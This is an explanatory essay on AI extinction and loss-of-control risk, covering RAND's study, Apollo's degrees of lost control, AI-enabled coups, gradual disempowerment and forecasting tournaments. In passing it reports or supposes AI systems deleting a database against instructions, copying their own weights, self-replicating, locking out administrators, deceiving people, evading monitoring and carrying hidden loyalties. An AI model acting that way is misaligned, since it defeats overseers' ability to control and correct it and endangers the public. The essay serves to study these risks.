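In 2025, the American research organization RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilization did not count as extinction, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species.

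The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They found nuclear war the least plausible route, even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

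The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss as a route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to infect them or kill them another way. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

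Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat. They were less sure what AI would add, beyond helping someone make the gases on a huge scale without inspectors finding out.

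Vermeer writes that, on any of these routes, an AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, be able to persuade or deceive people until it was too late to stop it, and keep running without people. The last requirement is a serious obstacle at present, because a disaster that killed most engineers would soon shut down the power stations and data centres that AI depends on. Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be very hard for AI, though possible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

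The study rules out extinction less firmly than that conclusion suggests. The team ruled out only the nuclear route, and they judged the routes mainly one at a time. The Sociable reports that they acknowledged a capable attacker might combine them. A less lethal pathogen could then cause extinction, because nuclear weapons could destroy the places where people survived. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

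The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected that RAND's study measured the wrong thing. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI system that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. This is a good objection to using RAND's result as a measure of the whole risk. But the occupation of the Netherlands ended five years later because armies from outside the country defeated Germany. A surrender to an AI system would be permanent only if nobody outside its control was strong enough to defeat it.

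Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject judging the danger by listing methods. They argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can predict who will win a conflict without knowing how. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, explains this with their example of Stockfish, a chess program that will predictably beat a human champion even though nobody can predict its moves. A far more capable AI system might invent technologies that no human has thought of, so RAND's three routes would be little help in predicting what it would do.

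Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI system could cause extinction without aiming at it. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they expect AI to consume the Earth's resources for some other purpose and wipe out humanity in the process. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to "die as a side effect". People have treated orangutans similarly, clearing their forests for land without wishing to harm them.

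This contradicts RAND's claim that only a deliberate attempt could cause extinction, but the two sides imagine very different AI systems. RAND's system would use weapons, germs and chemicals that people already understand. It would have to hunt down isolated survivors, and would have little apparent reason to do so unless extinction was its goal. The system that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would build so many power plants and factories that it left no habitable land, even on remote islands. Extinction as a side effect therefore requires planet-wide industry, which an AI system would first have to acquire.

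The comparison between advanced AI and the chess engine Stockfish leaves out how an AI would gain power, because both players in an ordinary game of chess start with the same pieces. If Stockfish started with only a king and a few pawns, a competent amateur would beat it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes the general point that intelligence is not the same as power. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals that conflict with what people intend, would have to get past security at AI companies and biology laboratories, while other AI systems might be monitoring its messages. It would also face billions of people and perhaps billions of capable AI agents, some of which might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead.

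Kraus also objects that the rest of the world barely reacts to Sable, the AI system that takes over in the book's story. Its developers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and nobody suspects AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. He finds this implausible, especially in a future where AI systems are already as capable as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect public alarm to help less, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks.

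Neither argument settles the question, because RAND's list cannot include weapons that nobody has invented, and the Stockfish argument assumes a gap in ability so large that the obstacles hardly matter. People will have time to add defences if that gap opens slowly, but RAND's estimate of the difficulty becomes much less relevant if one system moves far ahead before anyone responds.

### Degrees of lost control

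In ordinary speech, "loss of control" could describe an AI system that slips out of control for an afternoon or one that ends human choice without killing everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, limits the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a scenario would count if recovery were possible but extremely costly.

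Researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research had pointed out that ambiguity. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked through 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that matched some official definition of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rated those 12 on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

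The Apollo team divides loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" is easy to stop and causes limited harm, up to about $1.4 billion. That limit is the highest economic threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events, adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and the other four ended in extinction. Because none was a deviation, the team concluded that researchers who write about loss of control do not usually mean today's small failures.

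The persistence and severity scales are not fully independent, because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both. A permanent takeover that harmed nobody and kept the economy running should score very high on persistence and low on severity, but this method cannot produce that result. They left out gradual human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. Their concept of persistence concerns whether harm can be stopped, which is different from recovery. They compare it to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. People could therefore contain an AI system and still be unable to rebuild what it had destroyed.

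To see how one incident could pass through these degrees, suppose a cloud-computing company uses an AI agent to run its data centres.

| What happens | How long it lasts | What has changed | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores an instruction and deletes a customer's database. Staff cancel its access and restore a backup. | Hours | Nothing yet: staff know where the agent is running and can cheaply turn it off | Deviation |
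| The agent has already copied itself to rented computers in several countries, where the copies disrupt payment systems. | Weeks or months | Nobody knows where all the copies are | Bounded, if the damage is large enough |
| The copies also run hospitals and power companies, and have locked out the administrators. | Years | Stopping the system would itself cause deaths and shortages | Bounded |
| The system controls enough power stations, factories and armed robots to maintain itself and keep people away from the equipment. | Permanently | People cannot stop it at any price | Strict if everyone dies; otherwise the scheme has no clear place for it |

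The first stage has already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The third stage resembles "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario Stix and colleagues found in an earlier RAND publication. In that scenario, AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports nearly stops. People eventually take the systems offline and recover slowly.

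The agent may be no more capable at the third stage than at the second, but by then other people have come to rely on it. Recovery is extremely damaging at the third stage and impossible at the fourth, but in practice the boundary between them may be hard to find. If stopping the system means cutting off electricity to a continent, a government may keep refusing to do it for years. For the people living there, the result would be the same as if the government could not stop the system.

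Gruetzemacher adds that scenarios in which people can never regain control would vary in severity, and not all would lead to extinction, but all would last indefinitely. These scenarios include the bloodless takeover described earlier, which a scale based on economic damage does not capture.

No AI system was close to the fourth stage when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February. Such a system would need to make long-term plans, deceive people, avoid monitoring, and survive attempts to shut it down. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people, and someone would have to deploy it where it could do so. Models had shown some of these abilities separately in laboratories. In one experiment, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But models could not reliably pass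 the identity checks required to rent computers, and agents lost track of long tasks.

Part of that assessment soon became outdated. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Google's analysts reported the fully automated cyberattack nine months after the assessment. Keeping control of a power station for years while its owners tried to retake it would still be a very different achievement. Experts disagree about whether AI will ever be able to do this, and some expect monitoring would catch a dangerous system first.

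### Whether a dictatorship could last forever

People could also lose control of their future to a small group of AI owners whom nobody could remove. The AI systems would do exactly what those owners asked. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a human can, would make such a regime permanent. It begins with what has ended or changed regimes in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, changes in technology or society, and trouble from within.

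Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than 35 years, but the country held free elections within two years of his death. Advanced AI might help a regime survive its ruler's death. *AGI and Lock-in* describes whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a human mind on a computer. The regime could store a copy of the ruler's mind and consult it on new questions. An AI system designed to give the ruler's judgements might serve the same purpose. Advances in medicine could also keep the ruler alive for much longer.

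Defection has ended other attempts to rule by force. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed in three days. Until now, every ruler has needed soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. Military robots of this kind would not refuse an illegal order on moral grounds.

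Davidson and colleagues identify two other risk factors. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. For example, someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them at a critical moment, and an army might then buy the model without knowing this. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which might help them plan a coup that nobody else could foresee or resist. Unlike the earlier factor, which helps people who already hold power, these two could help people who hold no public office.

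Revolts often succeed because a government needs the people who are revolting. Strikes by Polish workers in the 1980s forced the communist government to bargain with the Solidarity trade union, since the country could not do without its shipyards and mines. If AI did most of the work, a strike would do the regime very little harm. Surveillance could also identify the organizers early. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* warns that AGI could strengthen state surveillance and control enough to make a society despotic.

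A dictatorship that avoids being overthrown by its own population can still lose a war, as Nazi Germany did in 1945. To be safe from outside defeat, it would have to control the whole world, reach a stable agreement with every other power, or have weapons powerful enough to deter any attack. Safety from outside defeat is probably the hardest condition to meet, but it is also the one a regime could meet once and then keep, if it prevented anyone else from developing comparable AI.

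Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built on AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more, if the major powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Their claim is about what is technically possible, and it covers many institutions that would not be dictatorships. Lasting that long would still require extraordinary stability. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual chance of collapse would have to average less than about 1 in 1.4 million, which is far lower than any human institution has achieved.

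The usual objections to the idea that a regime could last permanently are that it would make mistakes, face new rivals or drift from its original aims. To last, it would have to keep all of these risks very small. Computers make drift easier to prevent than it was for any kingdom or church. A regime could store thousands of copies of its founding goals in different places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. It could also restart its AI systems from the original versions, so that decades of experience did not alter their judgement.

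Perfect copies would not prevent mistakes, however. Goals written down in one century might have no clear meaning in a later one, and the regime would have to interpret them. Identical systems also share their weaknesses, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. If a regime used one AI model for its entire army, one hidden flaw could disable all of it at once. Using several models would reduce that danger but make disagreement among them more likely.

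Rivals could come from inside the ruling group. If a president and a defence minister both have authority over the same AI systems, each has a reason to change whom those systems obey. The rulers would also have to solve the alignment problem, since AI systems that only appeared loyal might eventually remove them. That could replace the human dictatorship with a permanent AI takeover, without freeing anyone else.

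AI might weaken states instead of strengthening them. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* describes a second danger, in which companies and other groups with AGI become so powerful that the state loses its legitimacy. Several competing groups could do great damage, but none would have the complete control that permanent rule requires, at least until one defeated the others.

The best reply to these objections is that the risk of collapse could fall over time. In the calculation about repeated attempts to recover, the chance of success fell so quickly that most of the opportunity was gone after two years. A new regime would likewise be weakest at the start, when rivals were still armed and its systems untested. If it survived and the annual risk kept falling fast enough, it might never collapse. Nobody can say whether a real regime could manage this, but one that lasted a few centuries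 would already be unrecoverable in practice.

The early weakness also means prevention matters most before anyone has taken power. Measures against AI-enabled coups include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, inspecting the systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most capable models. All of these measures depend on working institutions, and a successful coup could reverse them.

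### Losing control slowly

All of the outcomes described so far could begin without an attack. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe in one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one, in which harms that would not be existential catastrophes alone build up until they cross a critical threshold. Researchers usually treat these harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and the erosion of trust, as ethical or social problems.

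Kasirzadeh presents this as a gap in the usual view and quotes Ord as an example of that view. Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is "bad in sum". His definition of an existential catastrophe does not require humanity's potential to be destroyed quickly, but his idea of a decisive moment makes it easy to overlook a failure with no obvious date.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path. AI becomes capable enough for businesses to use it widely, then takes over jobs people depended on, until many can no longer afford basic necessities. Many AI systems and employers contribute, and no single one causes the result. Each disruption leaves society less able to cope with the next, until an event that might have done little harm twenty years earlier triggers a catastrophe.

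*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could slowly lose influence without any visible breakdown. So far, businesses have needed workers and customers, governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture has needed people to make it and pass it on. This dependence has given ordinary people some power even where they had no vote. If AI can fill more and more of these roles better or more cheaply, the people running each institution have a reason to rely on it. A company that refuses may lose customers to competitors that use AI, and governments may fear falling behind rival countries.

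The effects could reinforce each other. A government that raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can spend freely while asking little of their citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers the related possibility that AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also produce great abundance and human freedom.

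Kulveit and colleagues conclude that current trends and incentives could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, even if nobody designs a hostile AI system and there is no sudden leap in what AI can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also considers loss of control more likely to develop gradually than all at once. If so, some of the main attempts to measure the danger have focused mostly on the less likely kind. Apollo's study excluded disempowerment, and the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals with systems that actively undermine control. It mentions "passive" loss of control, through excessive reliance on AI, only in a note that refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy.

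The reply *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) questions whether the two accounts explain the mechanism well enough. It observes that such theories assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs support, because making advanced chips takes a stable power supply, international trade and investors who expect a profit, and the social damage in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario could disrupt all three. AI progress might then stall while people still had the power to change course. This is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' account, because an economy could keep growing and supplying chips while ordinary people lost their influence over it.

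Another objection is that people would see what was happening and stop it. Voters can tax AI companies and distribute the money, and require that humans make certain decisions. They have regulated dangerous industries before. Such measures are easiest to adopt while governments still need their citizens, but at that stage the harm may be too small to persuade many voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society, all of which take years even when people agree they are necessary.

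Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as accidental and places it among the scenarios from which people could recover, but with extreme losses. The harm should therefore stop if people break the connections between the systems. But his description of such cases includes people who have lost their survival skills or cannot agree to shut the systems down, and they might be unable to take the step needed for recovery. The recoverable category therefore fits the earlier part of the process better than the later part.

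### Whether there is an identifiable last chance

In the sudden scenarios, people could in principle name the day they lost control. A slow process might also have a last point at which people could reverse it, but they might pass that point without knowing.

Suppose, to use invented figures again, that switching off a society's AI systems would cost 1% of a year's economic output today, that this cost doubles every three years as people forget how to do the work themselves, and that no government could bear a cost above 25%. The cost would reach that limit after about 14 years. If it takes five years to agree on a shutdown and retrain enough people, they have to begin by year nine. In that year, the cost is still only 8%, the AI systems are working well, and few people see any reason to act. If the cost doubles every four years instead, the deadline falls between years 13 and 14. People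 would need to measure how fast the cost was rising to know which deadline applied.

Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to identify when control disappears, especially in advance, as the damage comes later. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control but nothing has yet triggered one. A misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction could do so. A slow build-up could thus end in a sudden crisis, years after the last good opportunity to prevent it.

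There may be no sharp boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable. The chance of reversing the process might fall from 80% to 50% and then to 10% over several decades without ever reaching zero. Greaves's definition covers this case because it depends on how much of the future's expected value is lost, and a long process can remove as much as a single event. However, the definition doesn't give people a date by which they must act.

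People would also lose control of some institutions before others. If they still commanded the police, the courts and the power stations, they could probably take back banks and newspapers run by AI, but owning every bank would not help much if AI ran the other institutions. It is therefore more useful to ask which institutions people would need to recover the others, and whether they could still run them without AI, than to look for one moment when society as a whole loses control. A hospital or a power company could test this by operating without its AI systems for a week each year and recording what went wrong. If the exercise became harder every year, the staff would have a warning that they were losing the ability to work without AI, though they would not know how many years remained before they lost it.

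## How a survivable disaster could lead to a permanent one

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops disasters from starting, response contains them while they are small, and resilience helps people survive those that are not contained. A disaster causes extinction only if it gets through all three. A recoverable global catastrophe has got through prevention and response. Whether it becomes permanent depends on resilience, and on whether people can restore the other two layers before the next threat arrives.

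### Multiplying the layers

In the model, the probability p that a particular threat causes extinction within some period is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, g is the chance that the response fails and the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that resilience fails and humanity dies out. Both g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

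With invented figures of 20%, 30% and 1%, the probability is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000. Halving any one factor halves the result. Cutting the first factor from 20% to 10% does as much good as cutting the last from 1% to 0.5%, although the first change is 20 times larger in percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that people should ask which factor they can halve the most times with their money. A factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, nobody could do much to keep the effects of a large asteroid strike local, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and storing food. The first improvements to any factor also tend to be the cheapest, so a large budget should usually be split among all three.

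The model covers only extinction. Including other unrecoverable outcomes would mean redefining e as the chance that a global catastrophe becomes permanent in any way, including through a lasting loss of control. That chance could be much higher, because a regime or an AI system can control the future without reaching the people on every remote island.

### Why the layers may fail together

The formula gives a badly wrong answer if someone estimates each factor separately and assumes the layers fail independently. Suppose each of the three layers fails 10% of the time in tests. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose all three rely on one computer system, which fails 5% of the time and disables all three when it does. Each layer also has faults of its own, which bring its total failure rate to 10%. Testing each layer separately would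 give the same results, but all three would now fail together in about 5% of cases, 50 times as often.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers of defence, but they warn against storing the plan for a power cut on computers that need power. AI could create a larger version of this problem. One model might screen orders for dangerous genetic material, help hospitals coordinate during an outbreak and manage food supplies afterwards. A hidden flaw in it could then weaken prevention, response and resilience at once.

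A capable adversary can attack all the layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a threat from someone deliberately trying to reach everybody. In their AI example, a leap in machine learning produces a system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Nobody prevents it because nobody expects it, the leap leaves little time to respond, and the system pursues the survivors. If such an adversary raised g to 80% and e to 50% in the invented example, p would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, more than 130 times the original figure.

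### A second shock during recovery

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. One event can disable the defences against another, and their small-scale example is the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A bomb at another airport in the Canary Islands had forced airliners to divert to Tenerife, where the parked planes blocked the usual route to the runway. Departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway itself, and two of them collided.

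In the invented example, if a global catastrophe doubled each factor for the next threat, the chance of extinction from that threat would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0048, eight times as high as before. The chance would stay that high only until people repaired their defences.

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) analyzes a scenario in which governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gases keep building up. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. This might cost only a few billion dollars a year, and everyone has a strong reason to continue. Then a pandemic or nuclear war destroys the ability to replace the particles, and the warming they had been preventing arrives within a few decades.

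If many countries were able to do the spraying, the initial collapse would have to be enormous to stop it. Baum and colleagues think that the Second World War would not have been enough, nor would the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza, since major industrial countries came through with their technology intact. If only one region had been spraying and only that region collapsed, other regions could take over and phase out the spraying slowly.

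Survivors of a worldwide collapse would probably farm by hand as their fuel and fertilizer ran out. People have lived that way for most of history, but not in a climate that changed so fast. A few days of extreme heat at the wrong time can ruin a crop. Farmers might not know what to plant each year, or might not have the right seed, and the scientists who could have advised them would probably be gone.

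Climate simulations support the speed of the warming, around 2°C per decade, or ten times the rate when the paper appeared. But Baum and colleagues say there is almost no understanding of how survivors would cope, and they describe their own account as exploratory. They cannot rule out extinction, but they think survivors might adapt and build a stronger civilization. Smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet for a time, which could partly offset the warming. The temperature might then drop suddenly and rise again as the smoke cleared, which could be just as hard to survive.

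A refuge that suits one disaster may also fail in the next. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, found none that is resilient to every kind. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade.

Society could come to depend on AI as the world imagined by Baum and colleagues depends on spraying. If AI systems repaired software every day, programmers might let it grow too complicated for people to maintain. Survivors of a disaster that shut down the data centres would then also have to cope with failing software. This is an argument by analogy, and it has no support comparable to the climate simulations.

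### War between damaged states

A disaster rarely hurts every country equally. Suppose a cyberattack cripples one nuclear-armed state and spares its rival. The rival may see a chance to win an old dispute, and the damaged state, fearing this, may threaten to use its nuclear weapons sooner than it otherwise would. If nobody can prove who launched the cyberattack, the two governments may blame each other. Their radar and phone lines may be unreliable, which would make a false alarm harder to check.

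Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe how a conventional war could lead to extinction. The war escalates to nuclear war, and some people survive, but civilization never recovers. Much later, another catastrophe that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills their descendants.

There is little direct evidence that a global disaster would make war more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that even regional wars could hinder global cooperation and so weaken many defences, but they don't measure the effect. Past disasters have been followed by both peace and renewed fighting. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 struck two regions with long-running civil wars. In Aceh, the Indonesian government and the rebels signed a peace agreement within eight months, while in Sri Lanka large-scale fighting resumed in 2006. Neither case is a good guide to what nuclear-armed states would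 do.

### Emergency powers that governments keep

In a disaster, a government may have good reasons to restrict travel, take over factories or postpone an election. But it may then keep extending these powers and use them to weaken the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that could make it give them up. If it also gains AI systems that can replace disloyal soldiers and officials, as the literature on AI-enabled coups describes, it might never have to give up these powers.

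Researchers have studied the erosion of democracy during emergencies, at least in its early steps, more than any other route from a survivable disaster to a permanent one. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The size of the effect is uncertain, since an earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59%. The earlier edition also compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already plans to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, so the association doesn't show that emergencies cause all of the damage.

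Weather gives a cleaner test because governments cannot choose when a storm arrives. *Storm autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu) found that storms in island countries between 1950 and 2020 reduced a standard democracy score by about 4% the following year. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, found that repeated natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely. It attributes this mainly to emergency measures, which can be hard to reverse.

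Floods seem to have had the opposite effect. Rahman, Anbarci and colleagues (2017) studied extreme rainfall in 130 countries from 1979 to 2009. Flooding gave governments a reason to repress dissent, but it also led to corruption in the distribution of aid, which made citizens demand more democracy. On balance, democratic conditions improved. The citizens' response depended on being able to see the corruption and protest against it, which a government with strong AI surveillance could make much harder.

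Legal limits on emergency powers may not be enough. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Most governments could apparently get the powers they wanted without breaking their constitutions. Temporary measures can also lead to permanent ones. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–2019 through emergency measures followed by a constitutional change.

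These studies concern democracies that weakened, and a weakened democracy can recover. The idea that a government could make its emergency powers permanent remains conjecture. AI experts expect AI to add to the pressure on democracies even without a disaster. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

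### Rebuilding too quickly with AI

Suppose a pandemic kills or disables half the engineers at a power company. An AI system could help the rest run the network, so managers give it access they would have refused a year earlier. They also skip months of testing, because the alternative is a blackout. The system works well, so the company trains fewer new engineers. Ten years later the economy has recovered, but nobody at the company can run the network without AI. If the same thing happened at hospitals, banks and ministries, the recovery would make a later loss of control over AI much harder to reverse.

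No study has shown that disasters push institutions into this kind of dependence. The closest evidence is a disagreement in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022. According to the organizers' summary on the EA Forum, some participants thought people would see AI control of critical systems as too risky to allow, while others thought the efficiency gains would be too large to refuse. They were discussing AI in general, but a disaster would strengthen the second argument, since there would be fewer people to do the work and less time to find them. If AI had caused the disaster, however, the public might refuse to let it control critical systems such as power stations.

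Competition could lead whole countries to take similar risks. If two rivals are rebuilding and AI speeds up the work, each month that one spends on safety tests lets the other get ahead. Both might prefer that everyone test properly, but neither wants to be the only one that does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this kind of danger a "commons risk", in which many people knowingly cause harm because they fail to coordinate.

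The race to rebuild is also mostly conjecture. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters in the 2026 survey agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but the survey did not ask about recovery from a disaster. An emergency can also speed up approval without removing the main safeguards. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, partly by reviewing trial data as it came in, but still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

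### Disasters that slow AI down

A disaster could also lower the risk from AI for a time, for example if a war destroyed chip factories or a long blackout interrupted the training of new models. Data centres might survive but have to give up their electricity to hospitals and water pumps.

A delay reduces the total risk only if people use it well. Suppose very advanced AI takes 20 years to develop, with a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe in each year. The total risk is about 9.5%. If a disaster stops the work for ten years and the work then resumes exactly as before, the total risk is still about 9.5%, spread over 30 years instead of 20.

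| What happens after the ten-year interruption | Annual risk | Total risk over the 20 years of development |
|---|---|---|
| Work resumes as before | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| People use the delay to make AI safer | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Safety researchers are gone and countries race to catch up | 0.7% | 13.1% |

These figures are invented, and there is little evidence about which outcome is most likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues come closest to describing this route when they note that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might accidentally make it harder for malicious groups to act. The same restrictions could slow research on a treatment. Destroying computing capacity would slow safety research along with everything else, and copies of existing models would probably survive.

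Disasters may leave people less able to deal with later threats. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that a civilization that avoids lesser catastrophes will be far better placed to face an extinction-level threat, because it will have more resources and be better able to coordinate. If a disaster could delay AI development by ten years, a deliberate agreement to slow it could achieve the same delay without the deaths.

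### What forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expect a global catastrophe to end in extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. They discussed their reasoning in teams and could revise their forecasts.

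The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of all humans die within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The EA Forum summary gives median forecasts of both for 2100, which can be used to calculate the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
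| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, according to superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of almost six on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but their ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk were fairly close. Both groups seem to have thought an AI catastrophe would be unusually hard to survive, which fits the idea of an adversary that attacks every layer.

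A ratio of medians can misrepresent what individual forecasters believe. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 12%, respectively. The medians are 10% and 1%, so their ratio is 10%. But the individual ratios are 50%, 1% and 60%, with a median of 50%, and none of the three believes that a tenth of catastrophes end in extinction. In the tournament, 30 AI experts answered one question and 29 answered the other, so the two medians also came from slightly different groups.

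The ratios depend heavily on whose forecasts are included. For dates after 2030, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what other people would forecast, because waiting for the outcomes would have taken too long. Among the fifth of participants who did this best, the ratio for AI falls to 8% for experts and 5% for superforecasters. Only five experts were in that group, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting what the world will be like in 2100.

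The ratio also differs from the chance that a survivable disaster becomes permanent, because it includes disasters that were never survivable. An AI system that killed everyone within a month would count as both a catastrophe and an extinction. If half of the superforecasters' 0.38% came from such sudden events, the chance that a survivable AI catastrophe later led to extinction by 2100 would be about 10% instead of 18%. But the tournament's definition of extinction leaves out permanent dictatorships and bloodless takeovers, so the chance of an unrecoverable outcome of any kind could be higher.

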